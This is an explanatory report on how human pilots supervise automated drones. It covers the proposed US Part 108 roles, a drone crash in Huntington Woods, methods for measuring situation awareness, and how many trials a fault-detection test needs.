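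Porat and colleagues tested several tools that should help operators catch up. The trend graphs showed how a reading had changed while nobody was watching, and cut the time to find the source of a fault from an average of 13 minutes to less than five in most cases. Another set of tools let an operator mark a list of places for the camera to revisit automatically, or tie one drone's movements to another's. With these tools, one person with two drones settled into the task in two minutes instead of six. The operators used the tools only in a later phase, so part of that gain may come from practice.

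The group also developed a display called Castling Rays that shows which drone currently has the best view of a target. Porat and colleagues consider it probably the most successful of their aids for operators who pass drones and cameras to one another. Returning pilots often want to know which drone has the best view, but the display does not show the condition of the drones.

These tests measured how well people did the task overall. They did not involve interrupting an operator at a chosen moment, changing something on one drone and timing how long the operator took to notice. The results therefore can't provide the time needed to regain awareness, which the fan-out formula requires.

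A short list of changes since the pilot last looked at a drone seems more promising than a replay of the flight. If the pilot has been away for 300 seconds, a replay at ten times normal speed takes 30 seconds, as long as the visit itself. A list such as "climbed 8 metres, HDOP up from 1.0 to 1.8, route changed by software" takes a few seconds to read. If the list cut the total waiting time from 45 seconds to 25, the fan-out would rise from 5 to 6.

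Like the map, the list would not reveal a drift in the position estimate. Each time the pilot returns to a drone that is flying low, they should still compare the video with a landmark, and they have to allow time for that.

### The roles in the proposed US rule

Regulators now face the practical question of how many drones one person may fly at once. Under current US rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one at a time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, called Part 108, for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which the pilot cannot see the drone. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects such a rule to help emergency services, infrastructure inspection and deliveries, if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right.

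The proposal would move responsibility from an individual pilot to the company. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would answer for the overall safety and security of its flights. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights and step in when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, and the drones are expected to be so automated that nobody steers them by hand.

Under the proposal, a company with a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, could operate a fleet of up to 100 active drones for deliveries, or 25 for work such as surveying and farming. The proposal did not set a single limit for all operations on how many drones one flight coordinator could supervise, so that number would presumably depend on the drone and the control system.

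The final rule may differ. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026, with a legal deadline of 7 December. One disputed provision would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. A coordinator whose map shows only aircraft that broadcast would get no warning of these aircraft. Ryan also reports that the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed aircraft and drones.

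There is a good case for relying on automation and holding the company responsible. Many failures happen too quickly for a person to correct, especially someone watching several drones. The MK30s at Pendleton, for example, fell for about four seconds. The company chooses the software, the sensors and the number of drones per coordinator, and it can correct a fault across the whole fleet. If the law blamed the coordinator instead, a company could give one person 20 drones and treat every missed warning as that person's mistake. Needing fewer people also makes drone services cheaper, which is a large part of the attraction.

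The Notre Dame researchers argue from emergency response rather than from Part 108. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer argue that human judgement and local knowledge are crucial in planning and guiding a mission, so designers should specify what people and drones each do. Designers using their method specify, for every mission, which decisions a drone may make alone, what it must tell the person, and when the person can overrule it. This kind of analysis produced the example of the drone that lands in the water as a beacon instead of returning home when its battery is low. Russell Bernal and colleagues add that somebody has to judge whether a drone is still behaving acceptably when several errors act together, which the drone may be unable to detect itself.

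Both arguments have a weak point. Making the company responsible does not help during a flight if the software fails to recognise its own error. A written role doesn't ensure that anybody has time to perform it, and Planke's students showed this when they left drones without the help the drones needed.

The arguments are compatible, because one concerns who is responsible for an accident and the other concerns what the person on duty is supposed to do. A company could accept full responsibility and still define the coordinator's job precisely. For example, it might require the coordinator to respond to a lost position estimate within 20 seconds, but not expect them to prevent a collision during landing. It would then have to show that one coordinator can meet the 20-second target when several drones lose their position estimates at the same time, which a drone-to-coordinator ratio based on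 the average flight would not show.

### The Huntington Woods crash

An Amazon delivery drone crashed in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, on 20 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, the fullest account, the drone had delivered a package and was climbing away when it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed. It was tangled in power lines, so the electricity company, DTE, briefly cut power to a nearby home to remove it. Carmody (2026), in *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*, reports that nobody on the ground was injured.

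These details come from press reports. The FAA was investigating and the NTSB was gathering information, but neither had published a cause by early December. The reports also differ about which wire the drone hit. CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home* quotes DTE as saying the drone crashed after getting tangled in an electric line. The drone may have hit the fibre-optic cable first and then fallen into the power lines, which would fit both accounts.

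Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*, quotes a person on the ground who suddenly realised that the drone was under a cable and was going to rise into it. A remote supervisor might not have been able to see this, because a camera pointing down at the delivery spot would not show a cable overhead, and a thin cable is hard to see on video from any angle. Investigators have not said what the supervisor's screen showed, how many drones that person was watching, or whether Amazon's maps included the cable.

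A supervisor would have had little time to react in any case. If the drone was 3 metres below the cable and climbed at 2 metres a second (both invented figures), it would have reached the cable in a second and a half. It would have been better for the software to wait, while the drone was still low over the yard, until a person had checked the space above it.

Such a check would take up a coordinator's time on every delivery. If it took 30 seconds, including the time to locate the drone, and each drone made a delivery every five and a half minutes, one coordinator could serve at most 11 drones, with no time left for anything else. A sensor that detects wires would save this time if it worked reliably on thin cables. The number of drones the supervisor was watching matters only if the investigation finds that the cable was visible on the screen, because otherwise a supervisor with only one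 drone would have missed it too.

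## Testing whether a pilot can judge the drone

A company can calculate that one coordinator has time for eleven drones and still not know whether the coordinator would notice if one was in trouble. To find out, researchers have to put pilots at a ground station, introduce faults and record what the pilots do. They have several methods for this, each measuring something slightly different.

### Ways to measure awareness

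The best-studied method is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The tester stops a simulated flight without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as "Which mode is the drone in?" With SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, the tester asks questions while the flight continues with the screens on, and times the answers. With SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, pilots rate their own awareness after the flight. The tester can also track the pilot's eyes, or introduce a fault and see whether the pilot deals with it.

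| Method | What it captures | What it disturbs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | What the pilot knows at that moment | Interrupts the flight | May partly test memory |
| SPAM | How quickly the pilot can find an answer | Adds a task during the flight | A question can point to the fault |
| SART | How aware the pilot felt | Nothing during the flight | Pilots cannot report what they missed |
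| Eye tracking | Where the pilot looked | Very little | Looking is not the same as understanding |
| Introduced faults | Whether and when the pilot responds | Very little, if faults are unexpected | The pilot may be right by luck |

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness, for example between two displays, in 85.5% of the studies that looked for one, and in 94% of those that followed the recommended procedure. SPAM did so in 64%. SPAM also harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. SAGAT stops the flight, so the pilot can answer questions without neglecting the drone. Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT, though they note that the evidence for its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews.

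When SPAM is used to test fault detection, its questions can alert pilots to the fault, because a pilot who hears "Is the altitude reading correct?" will check the altitude. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* that such questions can bias the results. They also describe the "look but do not see" problem in eye tracking. An eye tracker would have shown that the Watchkeeper crew were watching genuine video of the grass, but not that they had misread it.

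### Why confidence is not accuracy

A pilot who has not noticed the altitude reading drifting has no reason to report poor awareness. Most of the studies Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART self-ratings and answers to SAGAT or SPAM questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people whose flight went well may rate their awareness too highly.

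In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the site. Each pilot flew with 5, 10 and 15 drones, some of which lost their satellite position. The researchers froze each flight three times to ask about the mission and the state of the drones. Ratings and the accuracy of the pilots' answers both fell as the task became harder.

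| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on drone status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Score on mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while staying aware of the situation. Their scores suggest that 10 is too many for safety monitoring, because nearly all the drop in awareness of drone status came between 5 and 10. With 15 drones, pilots felt much less aware than with 10 but answered questions almost as well, although with six people that difference could be chance.

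The experiment also departed from the recommended procedure. Moens and colleagues advise against freezing a flight in its first three minutes and suggest random freezes three to six minutes apart. Three freezes therefore need at least nine minutes, but these flights lasted seven minutes and the freezes came at set points. The ground station also alerted pilots to position losses, so the scores do not show whether pilots would notice an error the software missed.

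A pilot's workload is not a reliable measure of their situation awareness. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) tested people who operated uncrewed vehicles in a simulated space-station inspection. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, but 30% of the participants showed no correlation between the two on either workload measure. A pilot who seems relaxed may be coping well or may have missed a problem.

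### A formula for flights beyond visual line of sight

McAree, Aitken and Veres (2018), in *Quantifying situation awareness for small unmanned aircraft*, tried to put a number on the awareness of the pilot and drone together. They wanted to compare flights in sight of the pilot with BVLOS flights, where the pilot depends on telemetry. They list four things that somebody or something must know: the drone's internal condition, its position, the surrounding air traffic and weather, and the hazards on the ground. For each, they calculate the chance that the drone or the pilot lacks adequate knowledge, such as the position to within 5 metres horizontally:

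L = v + (1 − v)[h(1 − c) + kc]

Here v is the chance that the drone does not know, and c is the chance that the radio link fails. If the drone does know, h is the chance that the pilot does not know when the link works, and k is the chance that the pilot does not know when the link is down.

For position, they assume that satellite positioning and the link each fail one time in 1,000. A pilot with telemetry loses track of the drone one time in a million, and a pilot relying on sight alone loses track one time in 1,000. The formula gives a total of about 1 in 1,000. Beyond visual line of sight, a pilot without a link cannot tell where the drone is, so k becomes 1 and the total rises to 2 in 1,000. The table gives the results for the three elements in their example, which assumes no ground hazards.

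| Chance of losing awareness, per 1,000 | In sight | BVLOS |
|---|---|---|
| Internal condition | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Position | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Air traffic | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.76 | 4.7 |

McAree and colleagues say the risk is 267% higher when the drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but 4.7 in 1,000 is 2.67 times 1.76 in 1,000, an increase of 167%. They present both sums as upper bounds. The BVLOS bound is loose because it counts each failure of the single radio link three times. Counting each failure once gives about 2.7 in 1,000, roughly one and a half times the risk when the drone is in sight.

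The formula also understates what a pilot loses by not seeing the drone. It treats position as lost whenever satellite positioning fails, even if the pilot is looking at the drone. If position counted as lost only when neither the drone nor the pilot knew it, the chance of losing it would be one in a million in sight and one in 1,000 out of sight. This keeps the same assumptions and adds that the drone and the pilot lose track of position independently. Flying out of sight would then multiply this risk by 1,000 instead of doubling it.

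All these probabilities are assumptions, because McAree and colleagues tested no pilots. The method is still useful for finding weak points, such as reliance on one radio link, and for identifying which human error rates need measuring.

### Does "loss of situational awareness" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that awareness is a useful concept. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticise their field for relying on everyday ideas about the mind, with complacency as their main example. They object that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them too widely.

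Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning that explaining an error by a loss of awareness is circular. An investigator sees that a crew did the wrong thing, infers that they had lost awareness, and then gives that loss as the cause of the error. For example, saying that the Watchkeeper crew lost situational awareness adds nothing to the fact that they cut the engine of a flying aircraft. The backward-facing camera and the inconspicuous alert explain much more, and engineers can change both.

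Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situation awareness. They argued that awareness is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and that evidence can refute claims about it.

The reply works for a method such as SAGAT because the tester scores the answers separately from the flying, so a pilot can score well and still fly badly. If that happened often enough, it would refute the claim that awareness improves performance. But the link seems weaker than supporters have suggested. Endsley's analysis of awareness and performance (first published online in 2019) averaged only the statistically significant results. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 38 of the same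 papers and included all 241 reported results. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29, so awareness scores accounted for about 8% of the variation in performance instead of 21%. A pilot's SAGAT score is therefore weak evidence of how well that pilot will handle a fault.

Other researchers keep the concept but apply it to the whole system. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, argues that situational awareness is spread across the crew, their displays and the software, so systems lose it, not people. For example, the crew of the drone that hit a bridge lost the warning about its compass at a handover, even though both members might have passed an individual test.

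A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend studying what people do instead of inferring their states of mind, and a tester can do that by introducing faults. The systems view is also a good reason to test the crew together, on the ground station they normally use, with at least one handover.

### A test for the search drone

Russell Bernal and colleagues had not yet tested their system with users in 2025, and they do not appear to have published such tests since. In their written scenario for locating a person, a flight succeeds if the marker is close enough to the person's true position. A drone could meet that standard even if its pilot misunderstood everything it was doing, so the pilot's judgment needs a separate test.

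For the search drone, such a test could mix four types of event into otherwise ordinary flights, at times the pilot can't predict.

| Event | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal but odd | The drone climbs 8 metres over grass that looks level, while the laser still reads 40 metres to the ground | Check, then let it continue |
| Sudden fault | A motor loses power and the drone drops below its target height | Land in the nearest clear spot |
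| Slow drift | The altitude reading drifts by 0.1 metres a second, so the drone sinks while the display stays steady | Notice that the laser or video disagrees, and climb |
| Combined errors | Altitude, terrain and position are each slightly wrong | Notice that the true clearance is too small, and climb |

In a test of combined errors, suppose the display shows 18 metres of clearance, above the example limit of 16. The altitude reading is 4 metres too high, the terrain model puts the ground 3 metres too low, and the drone has strayed 4 metres towards a 30-degree slope, which reduces the clearance by another 2.3 metres. Any two of these errors leave at least 11 metres of true clearance, but all three leave 8.7, which is below the 10-metre floor. The tester should also run flights with only one or two of the errors, to see whether the pilot stops those unnecessarily.

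The most dangerous faults should be introduced in a simulator, preferably one connected to the real ground station and onboard computer. A few trials should still use a real drone over open ground, because simulators can miss problems such as the radio delays that the Notre Dame team found only in the field. In these trials, false values should be added only to the supervising pilot's display, so that a safety pilot with the true data can take over if necessary.

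The tester should record four things:

- **Detection time.** What matters is whether the pilot notices before it is too late. If the true clearance starts at 20 metres and shrinks by 0.1 metres a second, the drone reaches the 10-metre floor after 100 seconds. A pilot who needs 6 seconds to respond has to notice within 94. An average detection time can hide failures, because it usually leaves out the faults that the pilot never noticed.
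- **False interventions.** A pilot who presses "hold" at every oddity will catch every fault, but will also keep interrupting the search.
- **The stated reason.** A pilot may land because the battery looks low when the real fault is in the altitude reading. The tester should ask for a reason after every trial, including those without a fault, so that the question gives nothing away.
- **The chosen action.** The operator should write down the acceptable actions for each fault beforehand.

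SAGAT questions can help explain why a pilot missed a fault, but they should be asked in separate flights because they may hint at what to look for. Moens and colleagues suggest three to five practice runs, then freezes of no more than two minutes, each with about 10 to 15 questions.

Even a careful test will probably overestimate how well the pilot judges the drone. People tend to behave differently when they know they are being watched, and a pilot who expects faults will look for them. Long uneventful stretches reduce this problem, but they also limit how many faults the tester can include.

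### How many trials are enough

Suppose a pilot detects 20 faults out of 20. If the pilot really misses a share m of such faults, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − m)²⁰. That chance is still 5% when m is 14%, so at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. For n trials without a miss, the upper limit is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Faults introduced | Faults missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
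|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 473 | 1 | 1% |

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a miss to show that a pilot misses fewer than 1% of faults. With one fault every half hour, that would take about 150 hours of flying. The limits also apply to each type of fault separately. If only five of the 20 faults were slow drifts, a pilot who caught all five could still miss up to 45% of slow drifts.

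Testing more pilots gives a better estimate of the average miss rate, but it doesn't show that each pilot is reliable. If 30 pilots each faced ten faults and nobody missed any, the average miss rate would probably be below 1%. But a pilot who misses one fault in ten on average has a 35% chance of detecting ten in a row, so a weak pilot could easily be among the 30. Repeated trials also aren't fully independent, because pilots learn what the faults look like.

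A small test can screen out pilots who are clearly unsafe, but it can't certify that a pilot is nearly perfect. In a test with 20 faults, a pilot who usually misses half of them has about a one in a million chance of detecting all 20, while one who usually misses 10% has a 12% chance. No test of this size could confirm McAree and colleagues' assumption that a pilot with telemetry loses track of position one time in a million, because that would take about three million trials without an error.

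### What regulators ask for

The CAA's *Appendix C* sets out eight areas of competence for British remote pilots, including situational awareness. Pilots should accurately assess the drone's condition, position and expected path, anticipate what could happen, and recognise signs that their awareness is slipping. They should also monitor automatic mode changes and be able to control the drone when its automation is degraded. These requirements are sensible and cover much of a supervising pilot's job, but the list gives no maximum detection time or miss rate.

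An examiner has to judge these competences from what the pilot does, and awareness is hard to observe. On an uneventful flight, a pilot who understands the drone may act the same way as one who merely trusts it. Moens and colleagues report that observers often agreed less about awareness than about other skills, such as communication, although the evidence comes mainly from healthcare.

Five of the six pilots in Xu and colleagues' main experiment held a Singapore licence, which requires pilots to inspect a drone, fly it smoothly by hand without satellite positioning and carry out emergency procedures. A pilot could do all of this well and still not notice that the satellite position had drifted. The proposed US rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would not require flight coordinators to hold a pilot's certificate, which would leave more of the testing to their employers.

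### Whether training helps

There are good reasons to expect training to improve fault detection. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people who monitor automation need to be skilled at the task, because otherwise they don't know what to look for and can't take over (recalled in Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024, *The ironies of ‘human factors’*). A small experiment by Kessel and Wickens supports this, finding that practice at controlling a system improved later monitoring.

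A newer experiment gave less clear results. Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, compared beginners with people who had used their vehicle simulator at least five times. The experienced group had higher SAGAT scores, rated their awareness higher and performed better. Pei and colleagues list this among their conclusions, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also did not assign people to training at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

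Training can also prepare people for the wrong problem. Hollnagel and Dekker point to the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose software could push the nose down. Before the first crash, the manufacturer had not told pilots that this software existed, so they could not practise dealing with it. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that systems often work only because people adapt to situations that designers and procedure writers did not foresee. Drone pilots therefore have reason to practise with unfamiliar faults as well as the standard emergencies.

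Comparing two training courses would take far fewer trials than proving that a pilot is nearly perfect. If a new course raised the fault detection rate from 70% to 90%, about 62 independent trials in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Ideally each trial would involve a different pilot, assigned to a course at random. The faults in the test should differ from those in the training, or pilots may only be recognising faults they have practised.
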